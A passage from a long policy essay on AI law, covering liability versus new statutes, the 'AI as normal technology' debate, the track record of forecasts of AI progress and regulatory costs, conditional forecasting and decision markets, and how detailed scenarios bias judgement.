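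The case shows that a technology law can age badly and take a long time to repair. It is weaker evidence that Congress should have relied on general law. The phrase "exceeds authorized access" is broad and left judges to work out the details, much like the standards Dickinson recommends. General law had also failed to cover some early computer misuse. In 1977 Virginia's highest court overturned the larceny conviction of a graduate student who had used his university's computer without permission, because the state's theft law didn't treat computer time as something a person could steal.

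The Act has unexpectedly come to apply to AI. Curl lists it among the general laws that already do, and gives Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity as his example.

### The dangers of precaution

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, gives a different reason to distrust laws that start from a frightening scenario. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible danger without waiting for proof. He argues that a strong version of the principle forbids everything, including precaution, because regulation creates risks of its own. For example, if a government bans a mosquito-killing pesticide because it might cause cancer, more people may die of malaria.

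People fail to notice the contradiction because they focus on the danger that is easiest to picture. Sunstein calls one form of this "probability neglect", in which a vivid bad outcome makes people stop asking how likely it is. After the September 2001 attacks, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving was more dangerous. A well-written dystopian scenario could affect a legislature in the same way.

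Self-interest can give regulators the same bias. Dickinson writes that the Food and Drug Administration gets the blame if it approves a drug that kills people, but hardly any if it delays a drug that would have saved lives, because nobody can name the victims. An agency that approves AI models would have a similar incentive. If it held back a model that could have found a new antibiotic, the patients who needed the drug would not know to blame the agency.

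Dickinson quotes Sunstein for his view that elected officials have strong incentives to act on excessive fear. But Sunstein doesn't conclude that courts should take over, because juries can neglect probability too. A jury sees the person a product injured but not the people it helped. He prefers that trained officials compare the risks on both sides. Where liberty is at stake, he wants courts to require clear authorization from the legislature for any restriction, so that a frightened executive can't impose it alone. He also accepts a limited form of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided the government takes the precaution's downsides into account.

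Sunstein's argument therefore only partly supports Dickinson's. It supports Neil Chilson's practice of writing stories in which a bill does harm, but a legislator who has read them may still vote for the bill.

### Rights and goals in court

Ronald Dworkin thought that legislatures may act on forecasts of what is good for society, but that judges should not. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he distinguished arguments of policy, which defend a decision because it advances a goal of the whole community, from arguments of principle, which defend it because someone has a right to it. A legislature can use either. Congress, for example, may subsidize aircraft makers to strengthen national defence, although no aircraft maker has a right to the money. Dworkin argued that judges should decide civil cases on principle.

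Dworkin had two main reasons. First, choosing between collective goals requires compromise among many interests, and voters can remove legislators who compromise badly but can't remove most judges. Second, it is unfair to take money from a defendant because of a duty that the judge invented after the event. In an English case Dworkin discusses, a contractor's workers cut a power cable and a factory had to shut down. He thought the court should ask only whether the factory had a right to compensation, not whether the economy would run better if contractors paid for such losses.

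The same distinction applies to the accounting firm whose AI agent paid a forged invoice. On Dworkin's view, a judge may ask whether the client has a right to recover her $40,000 from the firm or the developer, but may not make the developer pay because of a forecast that developer liability would produce safer agents by 2030. Richard Posner's pragmatic judge would consider that forecast relevant.

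Judges can't entirely avoid predictions, because in negligence cases they must consider how likely an injury was and how much it would have cost to prevent. Dworkin replied that judges can use such calculations to work out how much care people owe one another, without serving a collective goal. That seems right for a dispute between two parties. But Dickinson wants courts to choose among several liability rules for AI, each with known advantages and drawbacks, and a court that chose strict liability because of the incentives it creates would be making policy. If Congress leaves the whole subject to judges, they may make policy in the way Dworkin objected to, though they weren't elected to do so.

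According to Dworkin, a legislature's collective goal doesn't automatically override an individual right. A forecast that secret searches of every programmer's computer would prevent a disaster wouldn't by itself justify the searches. A similar forecast could justify a tax, a subsidy or a testing requirement.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of the case that leaves more room for policy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. Electric dynamos did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings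 around the new power source. Narayanan and Kapoor's later guide to the essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI and building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures justified by the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, such measures would make things much worse, for example by increasing inequality.

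They made the policy argument more concrete in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI is normal and concluded that its dangers could justify extraordinary government action. The reply gives three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal process of government. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification. The approval law would have the first two, since it restricts developers because of what criminals might do with their models, but not the third if Congress passed it in the ordinary way.

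Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions can keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long. AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, which is hard to get, and they estimate that widely available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. They would use that time to strengthen defences, for example by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and having experts use AI to find security holes in hospitals and power grids before criminals do. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

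Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect resilience to go smoothly. They accept that earlier government action might have reduced the billions of dollars of damage done by early internet worms. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly.

The 2025 essay described AI's measurable effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but AI has advanced quickly since then. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told machine learning researchers that AI was improving very rapidly at both software engineering and AI research. He still defended the framework, which he said holds "unless and until" past patterns break, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. He said he takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

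In November, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the three expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they want tests that would give early warning of recursive self-improvement. AI has improved fast at tasks whose results a computer can check, and they see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat these tests regularly, which is wise because one round covers only the models available at the time.

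Rapid progress in AI doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, which is about how slowly people adopt it. It matters more for misuse because, as they point out, a criminal doesn't need the years that a hospital may need to reorganise around a new system. Faster progress therefore gives defenders less time to prepare. Because their advice comes with a condition about self-improvement, it also depends on a forecast, though a more modest one than those they criticise.

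### Harms that courts cannot repair

Lasswell and McDougal would say the same of Dickinson. He describes every new statute as a wager that lawmakers understand enough to regulate the future, but leaving the law alone in 2026 is also a wager. His best answer is that leaving it alone is the smaller wager. A duty to take reasonable care doesn't specify which technology will cause harm or when, so it can be useful in futures nobody imagined. This resembles the scenario planners' case for robust options. Yet in the fictional loss table, liability alone also had the worst single result, a loss of 90 when developers lost control of their systems.

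Critics also object that courts act only after someone has been hurt. Defenders reply that the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful beforehand, and that people judge a problem better once they can see it. Courts can sometimes order a party to stop before it causes an injury, but whoever requests the order must persuade the judge that the harm is likely and imminent, which also requires a forecast.

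Damages also deter less when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its new model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If it cares only about money, it won't spend more than that on prevention. Damages also can't compensate people who have died.

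Some defenders of liability have tried to fix this without an approval regime. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. This helps only if smaller accidents happen before a catastrophe. A legislature could also require developers to carry insurance, but that takes a new statute, and insurers may refuse to cover a $2 trillion loss.

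Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defences such as DNA screening reduce the harm itself, whoever causes it. Their critics worry more about the dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor would leave for later. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that governments can give low priority to risks they class as "speculative", or wait to prepare for risks that aren't immediate. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) has promoted an essay on "radical optionality", which argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should go to great lengths to keep society's options open. That goal overlaps with Dickinson's wish to avoid locking in early guesses. But a government can also lose options by doing too little, for example if it has no experts when it suddenly needs them.

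A legislator can use Dickinson's argument as a test without accepting his conclusion, by asking a bill's sponsor which harm existing law doesn't cover. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that policy is likely to work better the more precisely lawmakers identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For the forged invoice, the sponsor might struggle to answer, because a court could already hear a negligence claim against the accounting firm. But if a developer discovers that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen, nobody has been injured, so nobody can sue for damages. General law also gives the developer no clear duty to tell the government, so Congress would have to pass a statute to require it.

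## How well people forecast AI and the effects of AI laws

A lawmaker who chooses between AI laws by their consequences has to forecast both what AI will be able to do and what each law would change. Researchers have graded many forecasts of AI's abilities, and most predicted slower progress than actually occurred. Hardly anyone has graded a forecast of an AI law's effects, because few such laws have been in force for long. Someone can also be good at one kind of forecast and bad at the other. For example, a forecaster might correctly predict that models will find flaws in hospital software by 2027 but wrongly expect an approval law to keep those models away from criminals.

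### Experts, chance and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many of his questions offered three outcomes, such as more, less or about the same economic growth. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts were roughly as accurate as someone who gives every outcome an equal chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extend recent trends. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

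Tetlock later co-led a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Some of the team's volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, beat the rest year after year. They started from how often similar events had happened before, split questions into parts, and revised their estimates often. But most of the questions were about the next year or so, and a law that Congress passes in 2027 still has to work in 2032. Tetlock has written that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier study fell towards chance about five years out.

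Starting from past frequencies is also harder with AI, because forecasters have to decide which past period to use. Someone who looked at the twenty years before ChatGPT would have expected much slower progress than someone who looked at the last two.

### The moving date of human-level AI

AI Impacts regularly surveys AI researchers about when machines will outperform humans at every task. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2060. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in October 2023, the median date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues report this shift and a larger one on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others.

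The researchers' answers also depend heavily on the wording. The 2023 survey also asked when the full automation of labour would be possible, and the median answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than the median for machines that outperform humans at every task, although such machines could presumably do every job. The exact years in these surveys are therefore a poor basis for a lawmaker's plans, but a large shift in the answers to an unchanged question is informative.

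The RAND researchers treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one, but AI Impacts has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with results from late 2024. The median researcher in that survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that forecast.

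Forecasters have revised their AGI dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, and in 2025 only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. Lawmakers therefore can't correct experts' future forecasts by subtracting ten years.

### Tournaments and panels

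Survey respondents rarely answer questions that will soon be graded. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts such questions in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

The superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent to the results that later occurred on three tests of language models, and the experts had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent. All four results depended on how fast language models improved overall, so the forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities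 would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 2 in 1,000.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024 was 32 times the real figure, and the experts' was 60 times. So the forecasters didn't underestimate new technology in general. A company can release better software to millions of people in a day, whereas someone has to build each carbon-capture plant.

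The Institute now runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Todd thinks the company leaders were closer for the near term, though a little too optimistic. In his view, someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. He didn't collect their predictions systematically, though, and company leaders have an interest in making their products sound powerful.

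The table compares some of LEAP's forecasts with what happened. Todd made two of these forecasts as a member of the panel. The Millennium Prize forecast comes from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed experts in August and September 2025. The task-length forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and Todd reports the others.

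| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves, or helps a lot to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% chance by 2027 (experts) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
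| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Five of the six forecasts were too low. AI had not yet passed the sixth, on the length of software tasks, but was close with more than seven months of the year left. Todd's two forecasts were too low even though they were higher than most people's. He thinks he made two mistakes. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise when they grow by a constant percentage. A score that doubles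 from 2 to 4 percent reaches 16 percent if it doubles twice more, but someone who expects two more points each time would predict only 8.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, shows how quickly AI can catch up with humans. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, humans scored 100 percent and the best AI scored 0.26 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Traders in a small play-money market, *When will the first model reach 50*, had at one point given a 52 percent chance that a model would score at least 50 percent before 2027. They did better on this question than the panels usually did on AI, but one question can't show whether such traders are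 reliable.

Forecasters have been more accurate about the economy. Todd, like most of the others, did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. A retraining law and a law on dangerous capabilities depend on different forecasts. Recent experience suggests that a legislator should expect new AI abilities sooner than the median expert does, but it gives her no reason to expect mass unemployment sooner.

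Forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress partly because of when their forecasts are graded. If someone predicts in 2024 that AI will reach a milestone in 2040, we'll know the predicted date was too late as soon as AI reaches the milestone, but we can't know it was too early until 2040. The first errors found in forecasts of dates will therefore mostly be underestimates of progress. Forecasts of a score on a fixed day don't have this problem, and many of those underestimated progress too.

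### Choosing whom to believe

On the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were further off than experts, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the formula. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP had come to expect slightly faster AI progress than the experts did. They expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030.

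In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions were no more likely to rate the long-term risks high, or low, than people who did badly, so a legislator can't tell whose estimate of extinction risk to trust by looking at who predicted the Olympiad result. Averaging experts' forecasts can also hide how much they disagree. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less.

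Congress could soon get forecasts cheaply from AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional human forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest in summer 2026, a lead that was far from statistically significant. A year earlier the lead had been about 20 points. But AI forecasters, like human ones, underestimate AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that in early summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

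Other forecasters also grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can't tell whether this record is good, because the predictions didn't come with probabilities. Getting about half right would be impressive if they were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties.

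### Grading "AI 2027"

The story *AI 2027*, which its authors now also use to test policies, is unusually easy to grade because it includes dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the speed in the story. At that rate, ten months of progress in the story would take about fifteen months in reality.

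In the story, AI could fix 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, by mid-2025. The best real system managed 74.5 percent. The story put the leading company's annual revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's was slightly higher, at about $20 billion. The authors concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, so the real speedup was well below the story's.

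The 65 percent figure comes from averaging first within categories, such as revenue and computing power, and then across them. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Averaging by category was sensible because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

The group's later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. AI progress did speed up, but the group had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025. The story's SWE-bench prediction had been one of its clear misses, so dropping these predictions may explain part of the increase. An estimate from an outside grader, using a list of predictions fixed in advance, would be more convincing.

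*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, while nearly everyone else predicted slower progress, but it came closer than most of them. It was sometimes too cautious as well. Todd points out that the largest company in its story had revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was already making about $65 billion.

It did worse on politics and on competition between companies. In the story, the Chinese government has brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and made getting more chips a priority. The authors think this hasn't happened, because they would have heard about it. They also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but by early 2026 they estimated the real lead at two months or less. Such mistakes matter when using the story to test a law. For example, a rule that slows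 down only the leader has different effects if three companies are level.

It is too early to assess the boldest part of *AI 2027*, the automation of AI research in 2027. Assessments can also go out of date quickly. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which assesses a long 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, used figures from the spring and found AI revenue well below the level he had sketched, about $100 billion a year. By July, according to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that amount.

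### What regulations turn out to cost

Forecasts of a law's effects have a longer history outside AI. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared official cost forecasts for 28 regulations, mostly American environmental and workplace safety rules, with later studies of what the rules had cost. The paper counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25 percent of the later figure. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

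Harrington and his colleagues also looked at the cost per unit, such as the cost of cleaning up one factory. For rules from the two main federal agencies in the sample, these estimates were too high about as often as they were too low. The estimates of total cost were too high mainly because officials had overestimated how much change the rules would cause. Some factories had already cleaned up, and others never complied. A rule that changes less than officials expected usually also does less good, so these overestimates help supporters of AI regulation less than they seem to in arguing that its costs will be lower than opponents fear.

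An approval law for AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose analysts expect 40 models a year to need approval at a cost of $5 million each, or $200 million in total, but companies keep 30 of those models in-house, where the law doesn't apply. The estimate of $5 million per model is correct, but the total cost is only $50 million, and the agency examines a quarter of the models analysts expected.

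Regulators overestimated unit costs when rules let companies choose how to comply. In 1990, Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Earlier forecasts of the permit price ranged from several hundred dollars a ton to more than $1,000. In the first years of trading, permits sold for less than $200 a ton, partly because power stations could buy cheap low-sulphur coal from the western states. Developers will therefore probably find cheaper ways to meet an AI rule that sets a target than one that prescribes a method.

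The White House budget office checked 47 rules in 2005 and concluded that agencies overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they underestimated it. Harrington reviewed a larger set the next year and found no clear bias in that ratio. Either way, a legislator who lowers the cost estimate should examine the benefit estimate just as carefully.

### The disputed cost of the EU AI Act

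In 2021 two think tanks disagreed by tens of billions of euros about the cost of the EU's newly proposed AI Act. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) had led a cost study for the European Commission, which proposed the Act. The study's figures implied that the Act's main requirements could add up to about 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk AI system, one that the Act regulates strictly because it could seriously harm people. The Center for Data Innovation, which opposed the proposal, used the study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost a fifth.

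CEPS replied that its critics had misread its work. They had applied the cost to all AI, although the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of applications to count as high-risk. Correcting that alone would reduce the estimate from €31 billion to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. They had also assumed that no company was already doing anything the Act would require, such as keeping records. The Center had also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Most of that was for setting up a quality management system, which CEPS said many companies already had.

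CEPS had the stronger argument, because the cost of a duty that applies to hiring software shouldn't be counted for a photo filter. But the Commission's own range was also a guess. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies use AI, classified 106 business AI systems under the proposed rules and found that 18 percent were high-risk, 42 percent were not, and 40 percent were unclear. Depending on the unclear cases, the high-risk share of the sample could have been from 18 to 58 percent. The sample doesn't represent all European AI, but it shows how much the total depends on a definition that lawyers had not yet settled.

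No outcome data yet show who was right. As of December 2026, no company has spent a full year under the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, and the EU has moved to delay some of those duties. Lawmakers also changed the text after the forecasters studied it, adding duties for general-purpose models as well as some exemptions. Once companies report their costs, analysts will still have to separate errors in the 2021 estimates from the effects of later changes to the law.

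### California's two bills

Opponents and supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Neil Chilson examined in his stories, made many predictions about its effects. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that the bill would threaten California's growth and slow innovation, and that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would hurt university researchers and people who share models openly. The bill's supporters expected it to make a catastrophe less likely without costing much, because the big developers had already promised to do most of what it required. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so these predictions can't be tested.

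Forecasts about the technology can still be tested after a bill is vetoed. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million, while SB 1047 would have applied to new models that cost more than $100 million to train. This supports Newsom's worry about the threshold, though R1 wasn't more dangerous than the best expensive models of its time.

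In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, yearly outside audits and requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

AI companies haven't left California since then. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, and their revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected. This is evidence against the idea that a transparency law would drive the industry out, but it barely tests OpenAI's prediction about SB 1047, a much stricter bill. No one knows how fast the companies would have grown without SB 53.

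The early evidence on compliance with SB 53 is mixed. Developers have published frameworks, but in February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework promised. OpenAI denied this. California's emergency services office doesn't have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027. There are no data yet on whether the law has prevented any harm, and there may never be clear data, because nobody can directly observe a disaster that was prevented. The law's sponsors could still have predicted measurable effects, such as how many incidents developers would report in the first year and how many weeks each release would be delayed.

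### When a correct conditional forecast misleads

Sarma and colleagues want conditional forecasts, with a separate estimate for each legal option. Such forecasts can be accurate and still lead a legislator to the wrong choice, because governments don't pass laws at random.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a serious AI accident next year. If the accident happens, Congress passes a safety law with a probability of 80 percent. If it doesn't, the probability is 20 percent. After an accident, the law cuts the chance of further harm from 50 to 30 percent. Otherwise it cuts that chance from 10 to 5 percent. In 1,000 imagined futures, the numbers work out like this:

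| | Futures | Futures with later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, then law | 240 | 72 |
| Accident, no law | 60 | 30 |
| No accident, law | 140 | 7 |
| No accident, no law | 560 | 56 |

Congress passes the law in 380 futures, and harm follows in 79 of them, or about 21 percent. It passes no law in 620 futures, and harm follows in 86 of them, or about 14 percent. The law makes harm less likely whether or not there has been an accident, but Congress usually passes it when the world has already become more dangerous. The two percentages are correct, but a senator who reads them as the effect of the law will wrongly conclude that it makes harm more likely.

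To find the law's true effect, the forecaster has to compare both options across the same 1,000 futures. If Congress never passed the law, harm would occur in half of the 300 futures with an accident and a tenth of the other 700, or 150 + 70 = 220 futures. If Congress always passed it, harm would occur in 90 + 35 = 125. The law therefore lowers the chance of harm from 22 percent to 12.5 percent.

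The bias can also make a law look better than it is. If states tend to regulate AI only when their local companies are already careful, those states will have fewer accidents even if the law does nothing.

Some forecasts leave out lawmaking. The AI Futures Project now gives its dates assuming that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible and no government slows it down. Legislators can use those dates as a baseline for what would happen if they did nothing. But if Congress does slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome whether the forecast was good.

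### Conditional markets and ways to correct them

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which voters or their representatives choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. For an AI law, traders would bet in one market on how much harm would follow if the law passed, and in another on how much would follow if it failed. Congress would have to adopt the law if the markets predicted less harm with it. Once Congress decided, traders in the market for the rejected option would get their money back.

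In the example, well-informed traders would price harm at 21 percent with the law and 14 percent without it. They would be right to, because they get their money back on any trade whose condition isn't met. If Congress followed those prices, it would reject a law that nearly halves the danger.

The easiest correction is to ask more specific questions. Forecasters could estimate harm with and without the law, both after an accident and in a year without an accident, then weight the answers by the probability of an accident. In the example, this again gives 22 and 12.5 percent. Forecasters have to account for everything important that affects both the vote and the danger, such as a classified warning that only some senators have read. They should also adjust only for things that the law doesn't change. If the law works by making developers test more, comparing futures with equal amounts of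 testing would hide its benefit.

It also helps if traders bet just before the vote, when they already know whether there has been an accident. After an accident, the prices would be 30 percent with the law and 50 percent without it. Without an accident, they would be 5 and 10 percent. Either way, the prices would favour the law. The markets can still mislead if the senators know something the traders don't.

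Randomizing some decisions would solve this problem more reliably. Suppose Congress let a lottery decide 5 percent of its votes on such laws and refunded the bets on the rest. The lottery doesn't depend on accidents or secret warnings, so the prices would reflect what the law does. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that a decision-maker who wants honest forecasts from such a market has to give every option some chance of being chosen. Legislators are unlikely to accept this for a major statute, and traders may lose interest if 95 percent of their bets are refunded.

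An agency could randomize on a smaller scale. If it had the staff to examine only half of new models in depth, it could choose them by lottery and later compare how often the examined and unexamined models caused serious incidents. With only a few dozen models a year, it would take a long time to detect anything except a large effect, and the comparison couldn't measure how well the law prevents a one-time disaster. It would still give Congress better evidence than if officials had chosen which models to examine by how dangerous they looked.

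Alexander expects AI forecasters to help because they can answer many more questions than people can. Allowing for ten yes-or-no circumstances means considering 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human team but would add only modestly to the computing bill for an AI forecaster. At least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that people in the field think the systems have improved but are still behind the best superforecasters.

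The Institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can save the game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times, so they can measure the decision's effect and compare it with the forecast. They can't rerun real events under a different AI law. Congress probably shouldn't rely on a system that fails in Freeciv, but a system that succeeds there would still have to predict how lobbyists and judges respond to a new statute, because the game doesn't include those responses.

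## Whether scenarios improve judgement or distort it

Estimating what an AI law would do requires imagining how events might go, and imagining them can change the estimate. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. A detailed story tends to make its ending seem more likely than it should. But people who think through several different stories often become less confident in their estimates, which is usually an improvement.

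### Why added detail makes a story convincing

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because a suspension could also happen without an invasion. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 percent for both events and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone.

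Students made the same mistake. They put the chance of a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2 percent, and the chance that an earthquake in California would occur and cause such a flood at 3.1 percent.

Tversky and Kahneman think the extra detail raises the estimate by supplying a cause. In their view, people find it easier to judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, and the higher answer to the easier question raises their estimate for both. In another problem, 58 percent of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers asked about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, which broke the link between age and illness, only 29 percent made the same error.

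An AI scenario usually has much more detail than this. A writer who claims that an AI-assisted attack will kill a thousand people by 2030 can make the claim more gripping by adding a dismissed laboratory technician, a stolen model and a distracted regulator, but each addition makes the story less likely. The web essay *Burdensome Details* makes this complaint about futurists. It also warns that learning to spot the error in a side-by-side comparison doesn't fix the general problem. This matters for scenarios because a senator who reads one has no shorter version to compare it with.

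None of the forecasters in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each saw only one version of the question. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a danger that hadn't occurred to the others. If so, 0.14 percent was too low and 0.47 percent wasn't too high. Scenarios are supposed to correct such failures of imagination. This explanation doesn't apply to the heart-attack problem, where students compared the two statements directly. Even where it applies, the estimate a legislator gets from an expert would still depend on which story the expert had just read.

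Stories can hide dangers as well as exaggerate them. Tversky and Kahneman point out that stories make success through a series of likely steps more convincing than failure in any of many unlikely ways. Suppose an approval law could fail in ten independent ways, such as a court injunction, a hiring freeze at the agency or the theft of a model, each with a 5 percent chance. None would make a convincing story, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

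### Imagining an outcome

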